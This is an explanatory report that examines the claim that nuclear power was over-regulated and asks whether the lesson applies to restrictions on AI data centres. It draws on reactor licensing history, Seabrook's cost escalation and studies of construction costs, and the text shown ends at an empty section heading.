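# Nuclear power as a warning against over-regulation, and whether it applies to AI data centres

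## What is the nuclear comparison, and who makes it?

The nuclear comparison is an argument against restricting AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, power supply and grid connections that companies use to train and run AI models. Its proponents say that nuclear power was safe and useful, that public fear led US officials to over-regulate it, and that the country is about to repeat the mistake with data centres. The argument became common in 2026, as more states and localities halted data-centre building. It relies partly on the history of reactors and partly on the claim that data centres are like reactors, although the two are very different kinds of facility.

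### What each facility does, and who approves it

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms in a reactor and uses the heat to boil water. The steam drives a turbine that generates electricity, which the owner sells to homes and businesses through the grid. A data centre is a building full of computers that use electricity for tasks such as streaming films, running chatbots and training AI models. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the building needs constant cooling, which often takes a lot of water.

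The debate uses two units that people often confuse. A kilowatt measures capacity, the rate at which a plant can produce electricity or a building can draw it. A kilowatt-hour measures energy, the amount produced or used at a rate of one kilowatt for one hour. A large reactor has a capacity of about 1 million kilowatts, or one gigawatt. American reactors run more than 90% of the time, according to the newsletter Public, which puts solar power at roughly 25%. A year has 8,760 hours, so at 90% the reactor yields about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours, while a solar farm of the same capacity yields about 2.2 billion. A data centre that draws a steady 100,000 kilowatts (100 megawatts) uses about 0.88 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so nine of them would use all of the reactor's output. Builders quote a reactor's cost per kilowatt, but households pay for electricity per kilowatt-hour, so a plant that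 is expensive to build can still spread that expense over a lot of energy.

Nuclear plants supply about 19% of American electricity. Data centres used 1.9% in 2018 (Gioino 2026, *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*) and 4.4% in 2023 (JPMorgan, cited in Pethokoukis 2026, *The axis of US decline*). The share is forecast to rise, but the projections vary. Alam, Tacke and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory give a range of 6.7 to 12% by 2028. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *The Cloud Has to Be Built Somewhere* cites the Electric Power Research Institute's range of 9 to 17% for 2030.

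Anyone who wants to build a power reactor in the United States needs the consent of one federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC reviews the design, the site and the environmental effects, and separate approvals are required for the design, construction and operation. Pethokoukis gives two recent examples. In May 2025 federal regulators approved a 77-megawatt design by NuScale, which did not give anyone the right to build it. In March 2026 TerraPower obtained a construction permit for a reactor in Wyoming. State commissions also have a say, since they decide whether a regulated utility may recover a plant's cost from its ratepayers, the households and businesses that buy its power.

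Data centres have no equivalent of the NRC. A county or town usually decides whether one can be built, and Fortune (2026) described municipal boards in January trying to fit the projects into their zoning rules, where they had any. Other bodies control the water and the power. In Box Elder County, Utah, the county commission approved a 40,000-acre project called Stratos, while more than 3,700 people lodged protests with the state's Division of Water Rights. If the NRC refuses a reactor design, it can't be built anywhere in the country, whereas a data centre developer turned away by one county can try another.

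### The argument in steps

Few of the people who make the comparison set it out in full. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Nuclear power was beneficial. It gave the public large amounts of reliable electricity with little pollution.
2. Fear of accidents and radiation produced heavy regulation.
3. That regulation made reactors expensive, and utilities stopped ordering them.
4. The regulation was excessive: it cost society more than the harm it prevented.
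5. The loss was large and lasting. The country burned more fossil fuel and forgot how to build reactors.
6. AI infrastructure is like nuclear power in the respects that matter.
7. So governments should not restrict AI infrastructure in the same way.

The claim that safety rules made reactors expensive is separate from the claim that the rules were excessive. The rules might have doubled the price of a reactor and still have been worth it. Or they might have been wasteful, while high interest rates and bad project management caused most of the increase in costs. The claim that the rules came from fear is prominent, but it doesn't show that they were excessive, because frightened people sometimes demand sensible rules.

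The argument depends mostly on how closely data centres resemble nuclear power. If restricting nuclear power was a loss, that was because its benefits were broad, its dangers were smaller than people believed, and the damage from the restrictions was hard to undo. An opponent can accept all of this and still deny that data centres share these features. The argument also counts only against restrictions of the kind that hurt nuclear power, and leaves open which other rules data centres should obey.

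### What counts as over-regulation

In this report, over-regulation means rules so strict that the last increase in strictness costs society more than the harm it prevents.

An invented example shows why over-regulation should be judged by the last increment. Suppose a severe accident would do $10 billion of damage, and a regulator requires three safety systems at $10 million each. The first cuts the chance of the accident by 1 in 100, which is worth $100 million in expected damage. The second cuts it by a further 1 in 500, worth $20 million, and the third by 1 in 5,000, worth $2 million. The package costs $30 million and prevents $122 million of expected harm, so abolishing it would be a mistake, but the third system is over-regulation because it costs more than the harm it prevents. If engineers found that it cut the risk by 1 in 900 instead, it would be worth about $11 million and would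 be justified. For rare disasters, whether a rule is over-regulation can therefore depend on a disputed estimate of a very small probability.

A strict rule is therefore not necessarily excessive. Badly designed rules are a separate problem, because they cost more than necessary for the protection they provide. The remedy is to redesign them, perhaps without giving up any safety. Unpopularity doesn't show that a rule is excessive, since a company may hate a rule that saves more than it costs, and voters may love one that doesn't. The relevant costs are those to society as a whole. A rule that makes a data-centre company, rather than ratepayers, pay for a power line mostly moves a cost from one party to another.

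In an interview that Pethokoukis published as *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the venture capitalist borrows a distinction between the seen and the unseen from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat. He uses it to stress that some harms are hard to see. People notice an accident, but not the reactor that nobody built or the illness from the coal smoke it would have replaced. He is right that any assessment of regulation should count these harms, but it should also count the accidents that safety rules prevented, which are just as invisible.

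### From AI in general to data centres

Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an early version of the argument in 2023, in a conversation at the University of Austin's Forbidden Courses programme. He was discussing AI in general, and the summary by his host, the investor Joe Lonsdale, *Marc Andreessen and the Case for AI Optimism*, does not mention data centres. Andreessen criticised the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows that it is safe. He told the audience that the principle "did not work well for the technology it was invented for", and that applying it to AI would be another catastrophic mistake.

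Andreessen was probably referring to civilian nuclear power, though Benzinga's report of the talk, *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*, ties the remark to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. A few months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that the principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The manifesto has no citations, so it gives no support for this claim about the principle's origin. He also wrote there that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths.

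Andreessen draws his fullest parallel in the Pethokoukis interview. He says President Nixon called for a thousand new nuclear plants and also created the NRC, which then approved no new plant for 40 years. He says AI now faces the same kind of fearmongering, and that medical advances will be lost as a result. His history is imprecise. He gives the target date for the thousand plants as 1980 in the interview and 2000 in the manifesto, while Pethokoukis elsewhere attributes the plan to the Atomic Energy Commission of the 1960s. Congress created the NRC in a 1974 act that President Ford signed. The agency licensed dozens of reactors to operate in the 1980s, though utilities had ordered them earlier.

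In that interview, Andreessen suggested that computing had escaped scrutiny for 40 or 50 years because microchips and software are tiny or immaterial, and people find it easier to fear a dam or an airliner. By 2026 AI had arrived in farming towns as large, windowless buildings with cooling fans and power lines, and his remark helps to explain why the argument shifted from software to construction.

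Alex Pfeiffer, a former deputy assistant to President Trump and White House deputy communications director, made the new version of the comparison in June, in the Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* (2026). He begins with the Clamshell Alliance, which fought the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire in the 1970s. The group lost, and Seabrook now supplies nearly 8% of New England's electricity. But Pfeiffer argues that opponents of nuclear power succeeded more broadly. Utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974 but had placed their last order by 1978, and they cancelled 67 planned reactors in the decade after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Suppliers and skilled workers dispersed. When reactor construction revived at Georgia's Vogtle plant, the project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. China, meanwhile, operates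 61 reactors and has 39 more under way.

Andreessen dwells on benefits that never appeared, while Pfeiffer worries about losing the ability to build. "The pause isn't temporary", he writes, and he expects a moratorium (a temporary legal halt to approvals or construction) on data centres to do the same lasting damage. By his dates, however, utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, the industry's most famous American accident. That makes it hard to blame the accident for the drop in orders, though fear could still have played a part because protest was already under way.

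Duggan Flanakin followed in September with *The Anti-Nuclear Playbook Comes for Data Centers* (2026), an article for the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?. Welborn (2026) reposted its opening on HotAir. Flanakin argues that opponents of data centres are using the same emotional tactics that stifled nuclear power. He does blame Three Mile Island, which he calls a "minor incident", for the 67 cancellations. He also argues that small reactors could already be powering data centres if the Integral Fast Reactor, a federal research programme, had not been ended in 1994. This is a guess about three decades of engineering and finance that never took place. Flanakin also grants that many Americans are "rightly riled up" about drinking water and electric bills, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear drives the opposition. *American Nuclear Runs Through Anti-Nuke, Anti-AI Roadblocks*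 (Flanakin, 2026), published in October, presents nuclear energy as overcoming the opponents of both nuclear power and AI.

After New York imposed a one-year ban on large new data centres in July, Adam Thierer wrote in the R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026) that such bans could come to resemble the "over-regulation" of nuclear power. A columnist in the Carolina Journal compared local fears of data centres to the nuclear panic, but conceded that the new buildings have "some kinks to work out".

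### The main reply

Critics answer that the comparison fails on local benefits, which matter most to the neighbours. They argue that a data centre consumes electricity rather than supplying it to the public as a nuclear plant does, takes up land and often water, employs few people once it is running, and benefits users and shareholders elsewhere. The Michigan politician Abdul El-Sayed, whom Garimella (2026) quotes in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, describes a humming warehouse that strains local power and water so that someone else can "ask meaningless questions" of ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* similarly argues that firms gain while communities bear the burdens. Many Americans seem to see a difference between the two, since 71% opposed an AI data centre in their area in a March 2026 Gallup poll, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. But the critics'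 argument has weaknesses. Garimella, who thinks the trade-off is hard to sell to communities, also reports that through 2024 data centres did not raise electricity bills and in some places lowered them. People who live near data centres also use online services. A reactor's benefits also reach people far from the plant, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that plants built to power data centres may bring their host communities little direct economic gain.

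### Neighbouring arguments, and three things to regulate

A better-known comparison, between AI and nuclear weapons, concerns catastrophic misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities between countries, and usually supports more control. One example, mentioned in Benzinga's report, is Bill Gates's call for a global AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to bombs. The comparison with nuclear power is about domestic safety rules and their cost, and usually supports less control. Scholars have reviewed the lessons for AI from nuclear regulation in general, but lessons about weapons don't carry over to reactor licensing, or vice versa.

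Nuclear power and AI are also physically linked, because technology companies want reactors to run their data centres. The American Nuclear Society's *How can nuclear energy support the rising energy demand from data centers?* explains that companies can buy the power through the grid, connect directly to a plant while keeping a grid connection, or operate off the grid. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that the government is using this demand to rush reactor approvals. That dispute is about how to regulate nuclear plants today, and someone on either side of it could accept or reject the comparison.

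"Regulating AI infrastructure" can mean three things. Rules for buildings govern where a data centre may stand, how much noise it may make and how much water it may use. Rules for electricity supply determine who provides the power and who pays for it. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a Trump administration initiative under which AI data centres are to "build, bring, or buy" the new supply they need, falls into this second category, although it is not a law. Rules for AI models cover what a developer must test, disclose or prevent before releasing a system. In *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet*, Manish Bapna similarly distinguishes frustration with how companies build data centres from distrust of what the buildings power, though he wants governments to tackle both together.

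The danger from a nuclear reactor is mostly inside the plant, so a safety rule for the reactor is also a rule for the plant. An AI model is a set of files that its developer can copy to a data centre in another county or country. A town that blocks a data centre can avoid the noise, but it doesn't make the model safer. Turner Lee and West also distinguish stopping construction from holding companies to account in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

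Some proposals deliberately use restrictions on data centres to restrain AI models. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026, would stop construction of every new data centre above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Its sponsors' complaints include electric bills, surveillance, deepfakes, lost jobs and an AI "that destroys the planet", and Sanders wants to slow AI development itself. The history of reactor construction may help to estimate what such a halt would cost. Whether the halt would be worth that cost also depends on how dangerous the models are, and the price of a reactor is no evidence of that.

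## How can safety regulation raise the cost of a reactor?

A safety rule can make a reactor more expensive by adding equipment and labour, or by making the same plant take longer to finish. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) calls these the "substantive" and "procedural" effects of regulation. American utilities faced both between the late 1960s and the 1980s, often together, because a new requirement partway through construction added work and delayed other work.

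Construction costs matter more for nuclear power than for most other sources of electricity. According to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, construction makes up 60 to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, whereas fuel makes up as much as 70% of the cost of electricity from gas. In a federal breakdown from 1980, about a third of the construction bill was for indirect costs, meaning engineering, supervision, inspection and temporary works. The engineering design cost nearly as much as the reactor itself. A rule that requires more design work or inspection can therefore be expensive even if it adds no concrete or steel.

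### Two licences

A utility in this period needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating licence to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued both until 1975, when the NRC took over. The permit application required a preliminary safety analysis but not a finished design. The regulator's staff reviewed the application, and a licensing board held a hearing in which opponents could take part as "intervenors". Once construction had gone far enough to settle the design, the utility applied for the operating licence and went through another review. Utilities could therefore start building early, but they could spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning whether regulators would accept the plant.

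Utilities that applied for a construction permit in 1966 waited 10.5 months on average, and those that applied in 1970 waited 37.7. Opponents caused some of the delay. At Shoreham on Long Island, they won a six-month postponement before the hearings opened in September 1970. They then read newspaper articles aloud for days, according to the utility's own account, quoted in Davis (2018), *Showdown at Shoreham*. But Montgomery and Quirk show that the average wait also rose in uncontested cases, from 8.7 to 28.3 months, though there were only three such cases in 1970. The Atomic Energy Commission had too much to do, because utilities had ordered 7 reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. It complained of a steadily increasing licensing burden in a passage reprinted in ANS's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*.

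### New rules and the reasons for them

Regulators published "regulatory guides", which describe design and construction practices they will accept. In a 1981 book cited in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The count is a rough measure, since one guide might cost millions of dollars and another might only describe what good engineers already did.

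The physical changes are more informative. Builders strengthened structures and added restraints to pipes so that they would survive an earthquake. They put barriers and distance between main and backup equipment, so that one fire or flood could not disable both, and shielded equipment from fragments that a broken turbine might throw out. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, estimated that such changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour per unit of capacity during the 1970s and tripled the design engineering. The industry had an interest in blaming the rules, but Komanoff, then a prominent opponent of nuclear power, used the same figures. (He now supports new reactors, as he explains in *Nuclear Power* (2026).)

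Many of the new rules came from discoveries about how reactors could fail. IFP notes that designers had ignored earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. The industry had also grown fast, and by the early 1970s utilities were buying plants up to six times larger than any in operation, according to Bupp (1985), in *Seabrook*. In 1972 and 1973 the AEC held 125 days of hearings on the emergency system that floods an overheating reactor with water. Outside critics argued that the system had design defects, and the AEC's revised rules vindicated them. Some of the later expense therefore came from correcting designs that manufacturers had sold too early.

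### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted rules that kept this to a minimum. For example, its hearing boards would ignore environmental questions unless someone raised them, and the commission would not consider changes to a plant that already had a construction permit until the operating licence stage. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ordered the commission to rewrite these rules.

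The judges told the AEC to consider temporarily halting construction and "backfitting" unfinished plants. A backfit is a change that a regulator requires to a plant already approved, under construction or running. The judges reasoned that altering a finished plant might be so expensive that the public would have to put up with the damage instead. Backfits during construction are disruptive, but waiting can make the same correction even more expensive.

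Pielke, citing earlier research, says the ruling affected 88 reactors then in permitting, construction or licensing. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, a magazine article from later in 1971, puts the number at 97, with about a third under construction. Both figures count reactors that faced a new review, most of which did not have to stop work. The AEC partly suspended construction in a few cases, and in November it let building continue at Calvert Cliffs because stopping would have been very expensive. Still, the trade journal Electrical World estimated in October 1972 that 48 plants had suffered construction delays since the ruling's effects became apparent. Pielke adds that the AEC stopped licensing for 18 months while it changed its procedures. The ruling concerned matters such as warm water discharged into rivers and bays, so it is stronger evidence about the cost of environmental review than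 about radiation safety.

### How a backfit becomes rework

Suppose a new rule requires an extra pipe, and the pipe has to pass through a beam. If the beam is still only a drawing, the designer adds a hole. If workers have already installed the beam, they must cut the hole on site and reinforce the beam. If the beam can't take a hole, engineers have to reroute the pipe, which may disturb cables and ducts that other crews have finished. Those crews wait, or go elsewhere and come back. A nuclear site could employ 5,000 construction workers, so even a short stoppage was expensive.

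Shoreham's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, described this problem in a 1982 brochure. It had finished the containment, the thick building around the reactor, fairly early. Rule changes then required more equipment in an already crowded structure, and removing one component often disturbed nearby ones. Contractors would not quote a fixed price for work that might change, so the company paid them their costs plus a fee, which gave them less reason to economise. The company was defending its own overruns in the brochure, but its account of the contracts matches Komanoff's.

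Individual requirements could look modest, but their costs added up. Montgomery and Quirk report that new rules for emergency cooling in 1971 added about $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor. They also cite an AEC study, which estimated that the environmental and safety changes of 1971 to 1973 together added about $90 million to the cost of a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt plant, or $90 per kilowatt. By comparison, plants that entered service in 1973 had cost about $250 per kilowatt.

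Regulators did not cause all of the rework. Montgomery and Quirk mention evidence that poor initial design contributed to rebuilding at Indian Point 2 in New York and Surry 1 in Virginia. IFP cites a 1980 study in which construction workers lost 11 hours a week to waiting for materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. A sudden design change can cause any of these losses, but so can poor management, such as ordering pipes late.

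### Nuclear-grade quality assurance

Federal rules also require builders to prove that the parts safety depends on match the designer's specifications. At Diablo Canyon in California, the utility could trace each circuit to the reel its wire came from, the crew that installed it and the manufacturer's test. When two components got in each other's way, workers had to tag and record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing, whereas workers at an ordinary power station would have just moved one of the components. The process took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times.

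Safety rules can make a material more expensive without making it better. IFP points out that the reinforcing steel in nuclear-grade concrete is the ordinary kind, and that much of the extra cost comes from testing and documentation. It cites estimates that quality control accounts for 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of that of its structural steel, and that some nuclear-grade components cost 50 times as much as industrial ones. Many manufacturers decline to do the paperwork, so the few that remain can charge more. Pielke cites a 2010 NRC staff study which estimated that these requirements added 15 to 25% to construction costs, compared with an alternative that matched the checks to the risk.

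Tracing parts helps a utility find out whether it owns equipment with a known defect. In 1983 the crankshaft broke in one of Shoreham's emergency diesel generators, which were meant to power the safety systems if the grid failed. Engineers found the same problem in that manufacturer's generators at plants across the country. It is harder to see why every pipe that was moved slightly needed such careful records.

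### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island lost cooling water and partly melted. The NRC then required changes to control rooms, more instruments, better operator training, and evacuation plans for the surrounding area. Bupp describes a near-total two-year pause in operating licences, which held up companies with nearly complete plants when interest rates were very high.

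According to IFP, the required changes added an estimated 10% to labour costs and 15% to material costs for a new plant. For plants already under construction at the time of the accident, Pielke cites research by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus that found a median overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, 2.8 times that of plants finished before it. Because the figure excludes interest, he infers that physical rework and redesign explain the difference. But it also includes the wages of idle crews and the costs of bad management and all the rules of the 1970s, so the accident accounts for only part of the difference.

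### How delay turns into cost

A utility borrows money to build, or raises it from investors who expect a return, and a reactor earns nothing until it runs. Suppose the company spends the overnight cost C evenly over T years, at interest rate r. In each short interval dt it spends (C/T)dt. Money spent at time t then accumulates interest for the remaining T − t years and grows by a factor of e^(r(T − t)). Adding up all the intervals gives:

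Cost at completion = C × (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

At 10% interest, financing multiplies a plant's overnight cost by about 1.30 if construction takes five years and 1.93 if it takes twelve. A plant with an overnight cost of $2 billion would therefore cost $2.6 billion in the first case and nearly $3.9 billion in the second. The delay alone adds about 49%. At 5% interest it would add only 21%, so the same regulatory delay became much more expensive when interest rates rose in the 1970s. At Shoreham, interest made up more than a third of the cost, according to the company.

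The timing of the delay also matters. Before construction the company has spent little, so an extra year of review adds little interest. Once the plant is complete, the company pays interest on the full construction cost, and a three-year wait for an operating licence adds 35%. Pielke overlooks this when he calculates that each additional year of review before construction adds $700 million to a $10 billion project at 7% interest. That would be true only if the company had already spent the $10 billion.

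Inflation reduces the real cost of delay. If lenders charge 10% while prices rise by 7% a year, the real interest rate is only about 3%, and stretching the project from five years to twelve adds about 12% in constant dollars. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, calls most savings from faster construction illusory. At 10% interest, he argues, ratepayers are no better off with a $3 billion reactor today than with a $3.3 billion reactor next year, because they keep their money for another year. He is right about the payments, but customers who wait a year for the reactor also go without a year of its electricity, and the utility may have to burn coal or oil instead. The loss is small if nobody needs the power yet. That was often the case after 1973, when growth in demand slowed and many utilities chose to postpone their reactors, by two years on average.

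Delay adds to interest, and it also means paying engineers and supervisors for longer. But an early study by Bupp, summarised by Montgomery and Quirk, found that a plant's total cost had no significant relationship with construction time, though it rose strongly with the time spent waiting for a permit. Bupp suggested that a long review often meant stricter requirements, and that utilities then spent more to rush construction and make up the lost time.

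### Seabrook, from permit to power

The Public Service Company of New Hampshire chose the coastal town of Seabrook in 1972, after the AEC had rejected a site near an air base where a bomber might crash into the plant. The company planned two reactors with a combined capacity of 2.3 million kilowatts for about $900 million, with the first to be ready in 1979. A town meeting approved the plan unanimously.

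Opposition grew over the next few years, and the worst dispute was over cooling water. The AEC had ruled out cooling towers because they would spread salty mist, so the company proposed two tunnels under the sea, one to draw in more than a billion gallons of seawater a day and the other to return it about 40°F warmer. A local history at the Lane Memorial Library puts the cost of the tunnels at about $600 million. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, a local group, argued that the warm water would kill marine life.

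The regional head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the tunnels in June 1975. *PS of New Hampshire May Have to Scrap $2 Billion Nuclear Unit* (Lynch, 1976) reported that the company took an early approval as a "good faith" green light. The NRC issued a construction permit in July 1976 and work began. In November the same EPA official changed his mind, and the NRC withdrew the permit in January 1977, restored it four days later, then withdrew it again. The EPA's national head overruled his regional office in June 1977. A court set his decision aside in February 1978 because he had relied on evidence that the opponents had no chance to challenge. The NRC suspended the permit again in July, the EPA approved the tunnels again, and work resumed in August 1978.

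More than three years after the first approval, the company was building much the same tunnels, so nearly all the cost of these reversals came from the procedure itself. The company had also gambled. Time's *The Endless Seabrook Saga* reports that it had spent $400 million while the dispute continued, on the theory that a plant becomes harder to stop as more of it is built.

The opponents' own history, Clamshell Alliance's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League* (2023), credits the cooling case with the only shutdown of construction in nearly a quarter-century of lawsuits and demonstrations. The hearings were less famous than the protests, where police arrested more than 1,400 people at the site in the spring of 1977.

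Bupp's history supplies most of the cost estimates below. They are in the dollars of the time and include interest.

| Date | Cost of the project | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $0.9 billion | Original plan for two reactors |
| 1976 | $2 billion | Cooling dispute; construction begins |
| March 1979 | $2.6 billion | Work has resumed after the permit reversals |
| March 1980 | $3.2 billion | Redesign after Three Mile Island |
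| End of 1982 | $5.25 billion | Mainly added interest |
| March 1984 | $10.1 billion | Builder's estimate, which the utility rejected |
| 1990 | Nearly $7 billion | One reactor starts generating |

The estimate had more than doubled by the end of 1976, before the NRC first withdrew the permit, so the stoppages can't have caused that part of the increase. The tunnels may account for some of it. Bupp also notes that the early figures were optimistic targets for managers rather than real estimates.

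Political opposition then made Seabrook harder to finance. In 1977 the state allowed a 20% rate increase, half of it for Seabrook. The outcry helped elect a governor who banned charging customers for unfinished plants, so the company had to find the money elsewhere. Bupp argues that it could have abandoned Seabrook in 1980 with painful but bearable losses. Instead it kept building and paying dividends, risking its survival on a project whose estimates had always been too low. It stopped work on the second reactor in 1983 and filed for bankruptcy in 1988.

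The first reactor was finished in 1986, but the fight over its operating licence lasted until 1990. According to the UNH Library, the Anti-Pollution League and the attorney general of Massachusetts argued that the evacuation plans were inadequate. Each month of delay added interest on a finished plant. Abel puts the final cost at nearly $7 billion, 14 years after the permit. Assigning the whole sum to the one reactor that runs gives about $6,100 per kilowatt, against $390 in the original plan. Consumer prices roughly tripled in the meantime, so the real increase was about fivefold.

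### Strict rules and changing rules

Komanoff complained in 1985 that most discussions failed to separate the effect of stricter requirements from the effect of changing them. A rule that demands thicker concrete raises the cost of every plant, but a builder who knows about it in advance can design for it and learn to meet it more cheaply with practice. A rule that changes after the concrete has set can cost far more, even if the new standard is only slightly higher. The two effects also compound, because under strict quality assurance each alteration needs another round of drawings, approvals and tests.

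Relaxing a rule that is too strict requires evidence that the last increment of strictness costs more than the harm it prevents. If the problem is that rules change too often, regulators can keep the same level of safety and settle the requirements before construction starts. France's state utility did something similar by saving its engineers' new ideas for the next series of reactors. The US Navy is an even better example, because its reactors are subject to very strict safety and quality rules. It reused one reactor design in 98 submarines and fixed the requirements for its Virginia-class submarines early, and it has often kept costs under control. Even with stable rules, though, nuclear ships cost more than conventional ones.

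Freezing a design before construction can also raise costs. In the 1990s the United States replaced the two-stage process with a combined licence for a fully specified design. IFP reports that this made small changes on site harder, because any departure from the approved design needed extra layers of approval. The new reactors at Vogtle turned out to be difficult to build as designed and needed many such changes.

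A freeze also leaves known faults in place. If engineers discover during construction that an emergency cooling system might not work, the regulator should require a fix at that plant, not just at the next one. The NRC later adopted limits on backfits that are meant to distinguish such faults from minor improvements. Good management can also reduce the added cost. A 1985 Forbes article, reposted by the blog Blowhard Windbag (2011), compared plants built under the same federal rules and found that Duke Power's McGuire 2 had cost $932 per kilowatt and Shoreham $5,192.

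## How much of the rise in reactor costs was due to regulation?

Regulation was one of the main reasons American reactors became so expensive, but no study has isolated its share of the increase. The two most quoted figures, 2.8-fold and 72%, measure something else. According to Pielke, a reactor cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest, while the most expensive one completed after Three Mile Island cost nearly $11,000.

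### Orders and cancellations

Pfeiffer himself writes in the Washington Examiner that utilities placed their last order in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*). About 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident (Hultman and Koomey 2013, *Three Mile Island*). Pfeiffer counts 253 orders in total, nearly half of which were never completed. He counts 67 cancellations after the accident, which roughly fits the remaining 60%.

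| Date | Orders and cancellations | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–67 | Orders rise from 7 to 31 a year | Electricity demand grows about 7% a year |
| 1971 | Orders continue | Calvert Cliffs ruling |
| 1973 | Utilities place the last orders that they will complete | First oil shock |
| 1974 | More than 40 orders, which utilities later cancel | Utilities have 27% more capacity than peak demand |
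| 1978 | Last order for three decades | Demand growth has fallen to about 3% |
| 1979 | Last construction permits | Three Mile Island; second oil shock |
| 1980s | Most of the 67 later cancellations | Interest rates peak at about 20%; spare capacity stays high |

Weak demand explains much of this. At 7% growth, electricity use doubles in ten years, about the time a utility needed to plan and build a reactor, but at 3% it rises by only a third. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than their peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity had little reason to order a reactor, even at a good price. High interest rates also discouraged orders.

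Regulation could still be partly to blame even though orders ended before the accident. Calvert Cliffs and the other rule changes of the early 1970s had already made reactors more expensive before demand slowed. A surplus of electricity can't directly explain why each kilowatt of nuclear capacity cost several times more than before, but it could have raised costs indirectly when a utility slowed work on a plant it no longer needed and kept paying the engineers and supervisors. Koomey and Hultman think we will probably never know exactly how much each cause contributed, though they are convinced that the other causes together did more than the accident to prevent new orders.

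### The plants caught by Three Mile Island

The 2.8-fold figure comes from a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, who collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those built worldwide. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, which summarises the findings in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. Among these later reactors, those that took longer also cost more, even before interest. The three researchers inferred that licensing, regulatory delays or backfits had contributed significantly to the higher costs.

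The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the accident. Costs were already rising in the 1970s, so reactors finished in the 1980s would have cost more than earlier ones anyway. The study also groups reactors by whether they were finished before the accident, which puts a disproportionate number of troubled projects in the later group, regardless of what the regulator did. Of two plants begun in 1971, a well-run one might have started up in 1977 and joined the earlier group, while a badly run one might still have been under construction in 1979. Costs within the later group also vary widely. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, so the new rules did not make a 13-year construction period inevitable.

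Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) raised other objections in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, mainly that overnight cost omits interest, although long construction times are a large part of what makes reactors a risky investment. They also complained that the researchers had not released their data, which the Breakthrough Institute now offers for download, and that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Adding that sum would raise the French total from €73 billion to €83 billion, a substantial correction but far too small to close the gap between France and the United States.

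Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that interest rates and financing arrangements vary so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in construction costs. They are right to leave interest out if the aim is to separate the effect of regulation from that of interest rates. But their measure misses part of regulation's effect on costs, because delays caused by regulators also add interest.

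Overnight cost leaves out interest during construction, which was large. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. Total cost was therefore about 1.5 times the overnight cost for the older plants and 2.9 times for the newer ones. At the same overnight cost, a newer plant would have cost about 86% more in total than an older one. Longer construction and higher interest rates both raised the interest share, and some of the extra interest only compensated lenders for inflation.

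### What the 72% figure measures

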